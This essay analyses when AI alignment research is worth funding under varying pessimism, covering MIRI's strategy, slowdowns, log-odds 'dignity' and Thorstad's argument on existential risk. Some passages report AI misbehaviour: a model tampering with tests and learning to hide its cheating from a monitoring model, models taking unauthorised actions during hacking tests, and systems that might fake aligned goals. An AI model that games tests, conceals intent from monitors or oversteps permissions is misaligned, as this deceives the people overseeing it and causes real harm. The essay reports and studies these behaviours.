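Donors have paid for the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Two donors then gave another $12.9 million, including $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, much of it on governance. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment work.

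So pessimism led MIRI to move its money away from alignment research, even though it was as concerned about AI as ever. This is what the claim about middling difficulty predicts. It is less clear whether alignment research as a whole lost money, because some of the donors might never have paid for it.

Many critics think MIRI is too certain. One commenter on its communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% without a global pause. The commenter thought it premature to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments and analogies. MIRI also rarely makes new predictions about what should happen before a catastrophe, so its theory is hard to check.

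Someone replied that we can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. But another reader pointed out that climate forecasters also make predictions for 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it beforehand. A donor has good reason to ask MIRI for similar interim predictions, because they would help show whether it knows enough to rule out progress on alignment. One critic thought MIRI's record was poor, because chatbots that mostly do what people ask had been easier to make than its early stories about disobedient genies implied.

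Other critics shared the concern but disliked the new priorities. One MIRI staff member thought that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. If that reader is right and alignment is solvable, MIRI's pessimism could help cause the failure that MIRI expects.

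### Would a slowdown make research more valuable?

MIRI's main objection to alignment research is that there isn't enough time for it, so a slowdown might make the research worthwhile again. Anthropic seems to see a slowdown and alignment research as complements. It wrote in June 2026, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up.

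Under the odds formula, a slowdown can make the next researcher-year worth more or less, depending on how quickly the odds of success rise with effort. Suppose alignment has a 5% chance of success, and a slowdown doubles the total effort before dangerous AI arrives. If the odds rise in proportion to effort (k = 1), the chance of success goes up to 9.5%, but the next researcher-year is worth about 9% less than before. If the odds rise with the square of effort (k = 2), the chance goes up to 17.4% and the next researcher-year is worth about 51% more.

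The value of the next researcher-year can fall because, as in any growing field, each one becomes a smaller share of the total. Starting from 5%, doubling effort makes it more valuable only if k is above about 1.2.

The table also shows longer slowdowns, and its figures are again illustrative arithmetic. In each cell, the left percentage is the new chance of success, and the right is the change in the value of the next researcher-year.

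| Total effort after the slowdown | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 7%, −32% | 10%, −9% | 17%, +51% |
| 5 times as much | 11%, −60% | 21%, −31% | 57%, +3% |
| 10 times as much | 14%, −74% | 34%, −52% | 84%, −72% |

A short slowdown can therefore make extra research more valuable, while a long one makes it less valuable. When k is 2, the value of the next researcher-year peaks when total effort reaches about two and a half times its original level, and returns to its starting value at about five times. Beyond that point, the slowdown has already achieved much of what extra researchers could have. This matters for proposals like the one in Axios' *First look* (2026), in which the United States, China and other powers would agree to a verified slowdown that spreads the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

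People who don't know even the order of magnitude of alignment's difficulty should use a k of about one half, for the reasons given earlier, and should expect any slowdown to reduce the value of each further researcher-year. They still have good reason to want a slowdown, since it raises the chance of success, but they can't argue that it would make their next grant more effective.

The answer is different for someone choosing a career, because a slowdown also gives them more years to work. If it doubles the time before dangerous AI arrives, a researcher who would have had five years has ten. When k is 1, each year is worth 9% less, but there are twice as many, so joining the field does about 80% more good than it would without the slowdown. When k is 2, it does about three times as much good.

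All of this assumes that a slowdown doubles *useful* effort, which it might not. Many alignment researchers study the most capable models, and a halt would leave them with older ones. If that halved what each researcher achieved in a year, doubling the time would produce no extra progress. The loss would be greater still if the AI systems prevented by the halt would have done much of the alignment research. So a funder who wants a pause partly to help alignment should care about what research it would still allow.

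Even if alignment is impossible in principle, a slowdown would give people alive now more years of life, and a permanent halt would prevent doom.

### Evidence that persuades people to stop

Research that can't solve alignment may still show that alignment is failing, which is the role Anthropic gave it in pessimistic scenarios. Suppose a project has no chance of finding a solution but a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing evidence so clear that a lasting halt becomes five percentage points more likely. If the halt would prevent doom, the project averts 50 microdooms, about three times as many as a career averts in the earlier model with 1,100 people in the field.

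The post about futility calls for this sort of evidence. It argues that if current efforts are doomed, it must be as easy as possible for smart people outside the field to verify the reasoning. Commenters noted that Yudkowsky's pessimism had not yet persuaded many alignment researchers, let alone anyone else.

MIRI is not currently focused on demonstrations of frightening abilities. It says that others are better at building them, and that the abilities it worries about most can't be demonstrated until it is too late. The second reason applies less to alignment failures, because a model can deceive its developers long before it could take over. But developers may not draw the intended conclusion from such failures. A commenter on the post about futility predicted that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, would see a fault in the company's news feed as evidence that alignment is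 easy, because engineers had noticed and fixed it.

Events in 2026 supported both expectations. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities. Some of those actions caused real-world harm or could have done. But the incidents apparently did not lead to a change of direction, since OpenAI also said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

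If alignment is hopeless, a researcher would therefore do the most good by finding failures that nobody can patch over. The best evidence might be a series of fixes that each worked on one model and stopped working on the next, more capable one. Researchers would have to try hard to make each fix work, because a company could otherwise blame the failure on a half-hearted attempt. Their work would look much like ordinary alignment research.

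### How extra work can make things worse

Such research can also do the harm that Martin warns of, by making a system look aligned when it isn't. In 2025, OpenAI researchers showed on a small scale how this can happen. A model they were training on programming tasks sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. It often wrote down its intention to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. When the researchers penalised the first model for such thoughts, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

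Suppose alignment is impossible, and a company will abandon its system if its tests catch it misbehaving, which has a 60% chance of happening. If a new training method hides enough of the bad behaviour to cut that chance to 30%, the chance that the company releases the system rises from 40% to 70%. Developing the method would make doom more likely, even though the company's test results would improve. If alignment were easy, the method would not do this harm, because the system would have nothing dangerous left to hide.

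Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, worries that *nearly* solving alignment could be worse than not solving it at all. A system whose goals have nothing to do with people, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have little reason to keep conscious beings around. A system with almost the right goals might create enormous numbers of them but make a mistake that affects how they feel. It might value minds without caring whether they are in pain, or an error in its code might make it pursue the opposite of what people want. People in the field call the danger of suffering on this scale an s-risk.

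That sort of coding mistake has already happened. During OpenAI's 2019 project on training language models with human feedback, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that people had rated lowest, most of it sexually explicit. The team was asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. A model not trained on human preferences could not have failed this way, because it would have had no reward based on those preferences to reverse.

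The threshold model can represent near misses with a second threshold. Suppose that 8,000 researcher-years of work are enough for a near miss and 10,000 for full alignment. Raising the total from 7,000 to 9,000 replaces extinction with something worse. Raising it from 9,000 to 11,000 replaces that worse outcome with success, which is a bigger gain than replacing extinction with success. If Tomasik is right, then as alignment gets harder, the value of extra work falls below zero where the expected effort is just short of a near miss, and returns to zero only where even a near miss is out of reach.

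How much this matters depends on how likely near misses are and how bad they would be. Suppose a grant adds three in a million to the chance of success and one in a million to the chance of a near miss. The grant does more good than harm unless a near miss is worse than extinction by more than three times as much as success is better than extinction. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering may well think a near miss is that bad. But leaving alignment unsolved isn't safe either, because a system with alien goals might cause suffering for its own purposes, for example by running detailed simulations of minds. Researchers can also reduce the risk of a near miss by designing systems in which no single error could reverse the goal.

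The danger is greater for people who have given up on full alignment and aim for the next best outcome. One commenter on the post about futility suggested building the best possible misaligned AI, one that would at least explore the universe in an interesting way and enjoy doing so. Another warned that this might create s-risks, and that anyone who doesn't know how to align a system should try to avoid giving it conscious states.

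Grace doubts that small errors are so dangerous. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because a future that lacked just one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless. Grace answers that a face without a nose looks wrong too, but neural networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. They make smaller errors, and Grace can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. But this argument doesn't cover errors like Tomasik's reversed sign, where a tiny mistake in the code drastically changes the resulting values. The success of networks at copying faces is weak evidence about how often that would happen.

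### The case against hopelessness

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has also complained that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. By that reasoning, any economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals must soon produce systems that pursue them ruthlessly, and a regulation that wouldn't stop every dangerous project is worthless.

The same mistake could make alignment look hopeless. Grace discusses the argument that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them more consistent, and so becomes more single-minded over time. This pressure may well exist, but it is "presumably of finite strength". Nobody has measured how quickly it would act on a real system, or how single-minded a system would have to be to become dangerous. Without those two quantities, we can't conclude from this argument that disaster will come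 within any particular period, or therefore that researchers will be too late.

This removes a reason for certainty, but it doesn't make alignment likely to succeed, because a finite force can still be strong enough to prevent it. Grace accepts that a system which understood its situation might only pretend to have the goals its developers wanted, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

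The complaint applies to pessimism about slowdowns as well. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* says that people in AI safety meet "mountainous challenges" in technical alignment with enthusiasm, but tend to dismiss slowing AI down because it looks difficult. MIRI now does nearly the opposite, regarding alignment as out of reach in the time available and campaigning for a worldwide halt, though it expects that to be extremely hard to achieve too. Either position could be right, but each needs an estimate of how much a given effort would achieve if spent on alignment and if spent on slowing AI down.

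Commenters on the post about futility also objected that unsolved problems always look impossible to people who don't know how to solve them. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, thought that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" the reach of science. One commenter said that ten years earlier they would have given SpaceX's Starship rocket about a 2% chance of existing, and pointed out that civilisation had put far more effort into studying asphalt than alignment. The post's author thought Starship was a poor comparison because everyone knew that such a rocket could work in theory, whereas solving alignment might be more like proving that P equals NP, which most experts think is false.

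Many pessimists also expect researchers to find whatever is still missing for superhuman AI within a few years, though they rarely claim to know how. If they can't rule out unexpected discoveries about how to make AI more capable, it is hard to see how they can rule out unexpected discoveries about how to align it. The same AI systems may speed up both kinds of research. MIRI noted that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026.

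Progress on capabilities is more likely than progress on alignment, though. Developers who want a more capable model can measure each attempt and try again when it fails, and they have far more money than alignment researchers. Nobody can check a mathematical proof of alignment against the real goals of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and a failure with the first one may leave no second attempt. These are reasons to expect alignment research to lag behind, perhaps fatally, but we can't be sure from them that it will produce nothing.

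One commenter who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism worried that others were overshooting it, going from "seems very dire" to "seems totally hopeless". The commenter had noticed that people tend to assume a problem is either easy or impossible. The difference between dire and hopeless can greatly affect how much the work is worth. Suppose a career in alignment would avert 16 microdooms if the problem were solvable. Someone who is 95% sure that it isn't should expect the career to avert 0.8, provided that the work does no harm in the hopeless case. That would save about 6,400 lives in expectation, though the same person might achieve more by campaigning for a halt.

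## Should one act as if the problem can be solved?

Someone who is 95% sure that alignment is unsolvable, but works on it anyway, can expect all the good they do to come from the 5% chance that it is solvable. So when they choose between two research projects, they can often plan as if alignment can be solved. This assumption goes wrong when people use it to choose between research and something else, or when they use it more than once.

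### When a hopeless world can be ignored

Anyone comparing two options by expected value can ignore every scenario in which both would achieve the same. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is of intermediate difficulty and an 80% chance that it is hopeless, and has to choose between two research grants. If alignment is intermediate, the first grant would avert 40 microdooms and the second would avert 10. If it is hopeless, neither would avert any. In expectation, the grants avert 8 and 2 microdooms, so the first is four times as good. That ratio would be the same if the funder put the chance of intermediate difficulty at 1% or 100%. The funder can therefore rank the grants without knowing how likely alignment is to be hopeless.

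But "hopeless" here only means that research can't help. Suppose a third grant would pay for a campaign to halt AI development, and would avert 10 microdooms in either world. Given how likely the funder thinks each world is, the campaign averts an expected 10 microdooms and the first research grant averts 8. A funder who considered only the intermediate world would choose the research, which averts four times as many microdooms there as the campaign, and would overlook the good the campaign does in the hopeless world. The hopeless world would also matter if one of the research projects could do harm there, for instance by hiding a system's bad behaviour.

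The low probability of the intermediate world matters again when the alternative is a different cause. Suppose $1 million of research would avert one microdoom in the intermediate world, saving 8,000 living people in expectation, and a health charity could save 200 people with the same money. A donor who assumes we are in the intermediate world will think research is 40 times better. With a credence of 20% in that world, research saves 1,600 people in expectation and is eight times better. With a credence of 1%, it saves 80, and the health charity is the better choice. The two are equal at a credence of 2.5%, or slightly less if we account for the many years of life that the people saved by the charity would lose in a hopeless world.

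Some longtermists, however, can ignore hopeless worlds even when they compare causes. If misaligned AI is going to end humanity anyway, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone does nothing for the far future, so pandemic prevention is as useless as alignment research in those worlds. To choose between the two, these longtermists need to know how likely the easy world is compared with the intermediate one, because in the easy world pandemic prevention still protects the future and alignment research adds nothing.

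Probabilities also matter when people choose which solvable world to plan for, as in Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI. In its note on AI timelines, Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by one point in the 2035 scenario. Even if the later future is 50% more valuable, the two-point cut is worth more than the one-point cut. But if the researcher thinks the 2027 scenario is only a third as likely as the 2035 one, planning for 2035 does more than twice as much expected good.

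### How convenient assumptions pile up

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's dialogue about the insecure drone company, the investor Amber reasons that she will probably fail if everything Coral has told her is true. She therefore suggests assuming that it is all false, since she could succeed only if it is. Coral asks whether she often says that, and Amber replies that she says it whenever her chances start to look bad enough.

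Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but thinks that "doing it more than once is sheer madness". The assumptions soon multiply until the person is planning for a world that has almost no chance of being the real one.

For example, an alignment researcher might assume that a new training method will work on superhuman systems, that dangerous AI is at least ten years away, that the leading company will adopt the method, that its competitors will copy it, and that nobody will find a cheaper way to build AI without it. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Each may have seemed reasonable to the researcher because the plan would fail without it. But a plan that needed only the first assumption would have about six times the expected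 value, even if it achieved only a hundredth as much when it worked.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 1 April 2022 in a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. The post leaves open whether it is an April Fool's joke, but in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish reports hearing Yudkowsky say basically the same things on other days.

Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. If it survived, he expected this to be because something unforeseen had made the problem easier. People who had faced how bad things were and prepared as well as they could might be able to take advantage of it, while people who had relied entirely on one particular piece of luck would probably have prepared for the wrong one. He also thought that schemes defended with "if this doesn't work, we're all doomed anyway" were usually harmful,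 because their inventors used that line to dismiss objections.

This doesn't show that expected value is the wrong way to choose, since the researcher with five assumptions would decide better by multiplying the plan's benefits by 0.03%. Yudkowsky complains that people who think this way don't keep count of their assumptions.

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes an informal exercise that gives some evidence that he is right. Three junior alignment researchers played Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players normally experiment as they go. Here they had to plan a whole solution before making a move and estimate the probability that each step would work. Each of them decided that their level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. One player lowered the estimate to 60% after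 failing. Each made three attempts, and all nine assumptions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

Results from three people playing one deliberately counterintuitive game are weak evidence about alignment research in general. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did better. One found the correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given their plan a suitably low chance of working.

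The players had a better excuse than alignment researchers, though. They knew that each level had a solution, so ruling out every other approach would have been good evidence for the one that remained. They went wrong because they hadn't thought of every approach. Nobody knows that alignment has a solution, so the fact that a plan needs an assumption is no evidence that the assumption is true.

### Counting gains in log-odds

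People who refuse to make convenient assumptions may find it hard to keep working, since doubling a tiny chance of survival leaves it tiny. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* lists three ways they can avoid giving up. The first is to change their psychology so that they do whatever has the best chance of working, even when that chance is poor, but this is very hard. The second is to change their beliefs by persuading themselves that they will probably succeed, but one false belief tends to lead to related ones, and they will start making bad predictions about AI. The third is to change their goal.

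Yudkowsky proposes the last of these. He argues that people should aim to raise the log-odds of humanity's survival, which he calls "dignity", rather than aim for survival itself. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million therefore adds one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second improvement saves vastly more lives in expectation.

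This goal removes the peak at middling difficulty. Under the odds formula, one more unit of effort raises the probability of success by k·p(1−p)/E, but it raises the log-odds by

k/E

The peak came from the factor p(1−p), which no longer appears. At a given level of effort, extra work adds as much dignity when success is nearly impossible as when it could go either way, so it is worth doing at any p(doom) short of complete certainty. The peak disappears because Yudkowsky measures the value of work in dignity, not because anyone learned something new about alignment.

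Besides their use for morale, log-odds help people who disagree about p(doom) agree about research. One commenter, who rejected most of the post's factual claims, imagined a great success that cut their own p(doom) from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but in log-odds the gains are about 1.2 and 1.0 bits, so the two would roughly agree on how much the research had achieved.

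Another commenter compared alignment to a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a random guess ten times as likely to open the lock, however many dials there are. With three dials, the chance rises from 0.1% to 1%, and with ten, it rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion. Two people can agree that someone has found a digit even if one of them thinks the lock will never open. But a thief deciding whether to try a few combinations would need to know the number of dials.

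Log-odds can also make it look as though work will change an outcome that is already more or less fixed. Forethought gives the example of a campaign for a new bill in a city council. In one version, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most councillors will follow, but the campaigners don't know what the decision is. In both versions, the bill has an even chance of passing.

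Suppose the mayor's decision leaves the bill with either a 0.1% or a 99.9% chance of passing, and that lobbying would double the odds whatever they are. Lobbying then gains one bit in all three situations. A campaigner who counts bits will therefore miss that lobbying raises the chance of passing by about 17 percentage points when the councillors are undecided, but by an average of only 0.07 points when the mayor has decided.

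### A lottery that log-odds get wrong

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who tries to maximise average log-odds will sometimes prefer a lower chance of survival. Suppose the choice is between a fixed 0.5% chance that humanity survives and a coin toss that sets the chance at either 0.1% or 1%. The coin toss gives a 0.55% chance overall, but the average of its two log-odds corresponds to a 0.32% chance. Someone maximising that average would therefore choose the fixed 0.5%.

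Their choice also depends on when they calculate the log-odds. If they first combine the two outcomes into a single probability, they get 0.55% and prefer the coin toss. If they calculate the log-odds of each outcome and then average them, they prefer the flat 0.5%. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, two gambles with the same overall chance of survival are equally good, whatever stages they involve.

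The commenter added that such a person might avoid learning useful facts. If a study would reveal whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, they have a reason not to run it because they expect it to lower their average log-odds, even though learning the answer can't hurt anyone by itself. When survival is likely, they make the opposite error and prefer an even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of *doom* to a flat 0.5% chance, although the gamble is more dangerous.

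They can avoid these mistakes by working out the overall probability of survival under each option before converting it to log-odds. The option with the higher probability will then also have the higher log-odds, so using log-odds won't change the choice between two ways of helping humanity survive. Log-odds make a difference only when people weigh survival against something else, and there they can mislead. A donor who goes by log-odds and would pay $1 million to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 67% would have to pay just as much to raise it from one in a million to two in a million.

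### Many small bets

Yudkowsky replied that log-odds are a guide for the short term, and that in the long term people should care about the probability itself. He compared this to gambling. Suppose a gambler can stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of ruin. The bet raises their expected wealth by 2%, but a gambler who takes ten such bets has only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding ruin. If they expect many more chances to bet, they do better to stake only part of their money each time, so that they can keep betting. Similarly, people with poor prospects who expect many more chances to improve them should collect small gains that build on each other and avoid desperate gambles that could destroy what they have.

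Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, and that ten separate projects would each double them. If all ten succeed, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1,000, which is a 51% chance of survival. Considered alone, the first project appears to add only 0.1 percentage points. But if the other nine are going to happen anyway, the first adds 17 points, because leaving it out would cut the final chance from 51% to 34%.

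A commenter objected that someone who expects to gain log-odds repeatedly should already be more optimistic. In the example, anyone sure that all ten projects will succeed should put the chance of survival at 51% today. If someone's estimate is still 0.1% after counting all the work they expect, they can't also say that future work will make their project worth 17 points.

A pessimist might still think there is a small chance of more progress than they expect. If there is a 1% chance that the other nine projects will happen, the first adds about 0.27 points instead of 0.1. Most of that gain comes from the 1% of cases where the other projects have already brought survival within reach. This is the soundest argument for a pessimist to keep working. It also brings back the peak that log-odds had removed, because the work is valuable mainly if alignment could go either way.

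### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds talk of dying demotivating, and suggests the phrase "playing to your outs" instead. The phrase comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who will lose unless they draw one of two particular cards should play as if the next card will be one of them, even if that is unlikely. Defensive play that delays defeat by a turn doesn't help if only winning counts.

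This is planning for the solvable world, and it is correct in the card game because the player loses in every other case whatever they do, so those cases don't affect which play is best. The player also knows which cards are in the deck and isn't deciding whether to spend the evening on something else.

Ladish warns that real life is more complicated, and that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He doesn't want people to bet on an unlikely clever scheme. But any plan for survival will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it's legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

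The earlier numbers support him on this, as long as people keep the low probability in the calculation. If a plan needs five things to go right and each has a 20% chance, raising one of them to 40% doubles the plan's chance of success from 0.03% to 0.06%. That would avert about 320 microdooms, which is a lot for one project, though doubling the chance of any of the five could be extremely hard.

Several commenters thought the phrase would encourage the mistake Yudkowsky had warned about. Nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive AI as a card player can list outs, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. For example, someone who stages a frightening public stunt because they see it as the only hope of a halt might discredit people who were about to persuade a government quietly. Another commenter expected that a hundred people acting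 separately on this advice would often work against each other.

Ladish was more worried that people would stop trying to make good plans. He had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. A critic accepted that most readers would benefit from Ladish's post, but pointed out that it is much easier to do great damage than to solve the problem, so a few reckless people could do more harm than the rest did good.

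If nobody knows which developments could make alignment succeed, general preparation may be better than betting on one. A commenter compared it to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. Preparation might mean training researchers who can change direction, or building tools that would be useful with several kinds of AI system.

Another objection was that the phrase discourages people from asking whether their best out is good enough. The commenter imagined a drastic or expensive action that might improve humanity's chances by 2% or by only 0.02%. A 2% improvement might justify a lot of pain that a 0.02% improvement would not. But a card player should take either improvement, because nothing in the game matters except winning.

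People still argue this way. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) defends work on technologies that would let parents influence their children's genes, partly in the hope that more intelligent people could help with AI risk. It argues in part that we should play to our outs (the ways we could still succeed), that outs are scarce, and that amplifying human intelligence is one. If so, that could be a reason to choose this plan over other long shots. But a funder who could also buy malaria nets would need to know how likely the children are to grow up before dangerous AI arrives, and how much they would then improve the odds.

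## How high risk in later centuries lowers the value of surviving this one

So far we have assumed that avoiding doom is equally valuable however likely doom is. That may be wrong for someone who cares about the far future. A person whose p(doom) is high because they think new technology keeps getting more dangerous may expect later centuries to be just as dangerous as this one. In that case, the future saved by solving alignment is likely to be short anyway, so saving it is less valuable.

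David Thorstad, whose conclusion Harris summarises, makes this argument in *High risk, low reward*. He defines "existential risk pessimism" as the view that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) is very high this century, say 20%. Pessimists usually treat this figure as a reason to spend more on reducing the risk. Thorstad argues that such a high risk makes the spending less valuable, unless pessimists also expect the danger to end soon.

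The argument extends a model by Toby Ord. Thomas Adamczewski, writing as Sittler, set out the mathematics at greater length in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad (2022) credits both in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

### A future with constant risk

In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1−r, two with probability (1−r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

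W = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by 1−r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves rW = v(1−r), and therefore

W = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 1%, it is worth 99.

If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value, v, and then faces the same prospects as before, with the same risk, r, in each century. Survival is therefore worth v + v(1−r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. That equals the value of five centuries when the risk is 20% per century and of a hundred centuries when it is 1%.

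Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. It raises the chance of survival by f·r, so

gain = f·r × v/r = f·v

If the risk is the same in every century, halving this century's risk is worth the same amount whether that risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of gaining five centuries, which is worth half a century. Halving a 1% risk adds half a percentage point to the chance of gaining a hundred centuries, which is also worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

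A century of human life is still enormously valuable, but Thorstad points out that a tiny fraction of that value may be small. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Thorstad considers the objection that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 1% risk, so it would be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. That comparison is even worse for the pessimist, because a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01·v/r, which is a twentieth of the value of a century when the risk is 20% and the value of a whole century when it is 1%.

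Later centuries may be better than this one, with more people living better lives. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 times. Growth adds much more to the value of the cut when risk is low, because most of the future's value lies in distant centuries that a risky world will probably never reach.

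Even permanent protection is worth little on the pessimist's assumptions. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, a project that cut the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, in this century and every later one would be worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

### How the peak disappears

Neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of percentage points describes what extra alignment work achieves under the odds formula. There, one more unit of work reduces the risk by an amount proportional to p(1−p), which is the same as r(1−r). If effort is the same in every case, we can write the reduction as k·r(1−r), with k now standing for the size of the extra push. Multiplying this by the value of survival gives

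gain = k·r(1−r) × v/r = k·v(1−r)

No source combines the two formulas in this way, and the result conflicts with the claim that extra work is worth most when the problem is of middling difficulty. The value of extra work no longer peaks at 50% risk. It is highest when the risk is just above zero and falls steadily as the risk rises.

If later centuries instead carry a low risk of 0.1% each, whatever the risk is now, survival is worth a fixed 1,000 centuries. The gain is then again proportional to r(1−r) and largest at a risk of 50%. The last two columns of the table show the value of a project that raises the odds of surviving this century by 1%, as a percentage of the value of one century.

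| Risk this century | Percentage points removed | Value if every later century is as risky | Value if later risk is 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50% | 250% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 9.9% |

A person with a p(doom) of 90% should value the project as much as a person with a p(doom) of 10% if later centuries are safe, but only a ninth as much if every century is as risky as this one.

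Reality may lie between these cases. Perhaps if this century is a hundred times as dangerous, later centuries tend to be ten times as dangerous. The gain from extra work is then proportional to √r·(1−r), which is highest at a risk of one third.

The peak stays at 50% even if later centuries aren't extremely safe. If each of them carried a 5% risk, surviving this century would be worth only 20 centuries, but it would be worth that much however hard alignment was. Later risk moves the peak only if it tends to be higher where alignment is harder. Thorstad is mainly asking whether reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, and that does require very low risk in later centuries.

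### How long the danger lasts

Many pessimists expect the risk to fall. The time of perils hypothesis says that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the dangerous period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit how they use that power and survive, while others perish.

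Thorstad agrees that a short time of perils could give work on existential risk astronomical value, but only if the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries (the paper's text says 160, but its table and formula give 16). The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

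Thorstad explains this with two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for them to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should spend their money on enjoying the time they have.

The length of the dangerous period also affects where the peak is. If it lasts N centuries at risk r, nearly all the benefit of extra work now comes from raising the chance of reaching the safe period, and

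gain ≈ k·r(1−r)^N × value of the safe period

Extra alignment work is worth most when the risk in each century, r, is 1/(N+1), where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. That is a risk of 50% if the danger ends after this century, 33% if it lasts two centuries, and 9% if it lasts ten. A pessimist who expects ten centuries of danger, with a 50% risk in each, therefore can't justify alignment work by arguing that it is worth most when the problem is moderately hard.

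Dangerous periods might also come back. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to worlds with several "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by safer ones. The time of perils is the case with only one filter. The paper also measures time in years instead of centuries and lets the protection last for any length of time. In one example, humanity faces a 20% risk over the next hundred years and a 0.01% risk in each year after that, up to year 10,000. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

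Muñoz Morán compares 20 scenarios that combine four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in value. If risk and value stay constant, a project that cuts the risk by one part in ten thousand for five years is worth about four hours of the present world's existence. A time of perils raises that to about three days. If value also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the project is worth about 55,000 years. The growth assumption therefore matters far more than the time of perils alone.

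Adding a second filter matters much less. In most cases it reduces the project's value by about a fifth, because humanity still has a fair chance of getting through both filters. If the protection lasts 2,000 years, a second filter increases the project's value, presumably because the protection is still working when that filter arrives.

Muñoz Morán suspects that a project's protection rarely lasts more than about 50 years, because political or technological changes undo it or someone else would have done the same thing later. A law limiting the computing power available for AI might last only until the next government repeals it. An alignment method might last longer if developers could keep using it on more capable systems, but a much shorter time if each new generation of AI needed a new one.

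### Reasons to expect safer centuries

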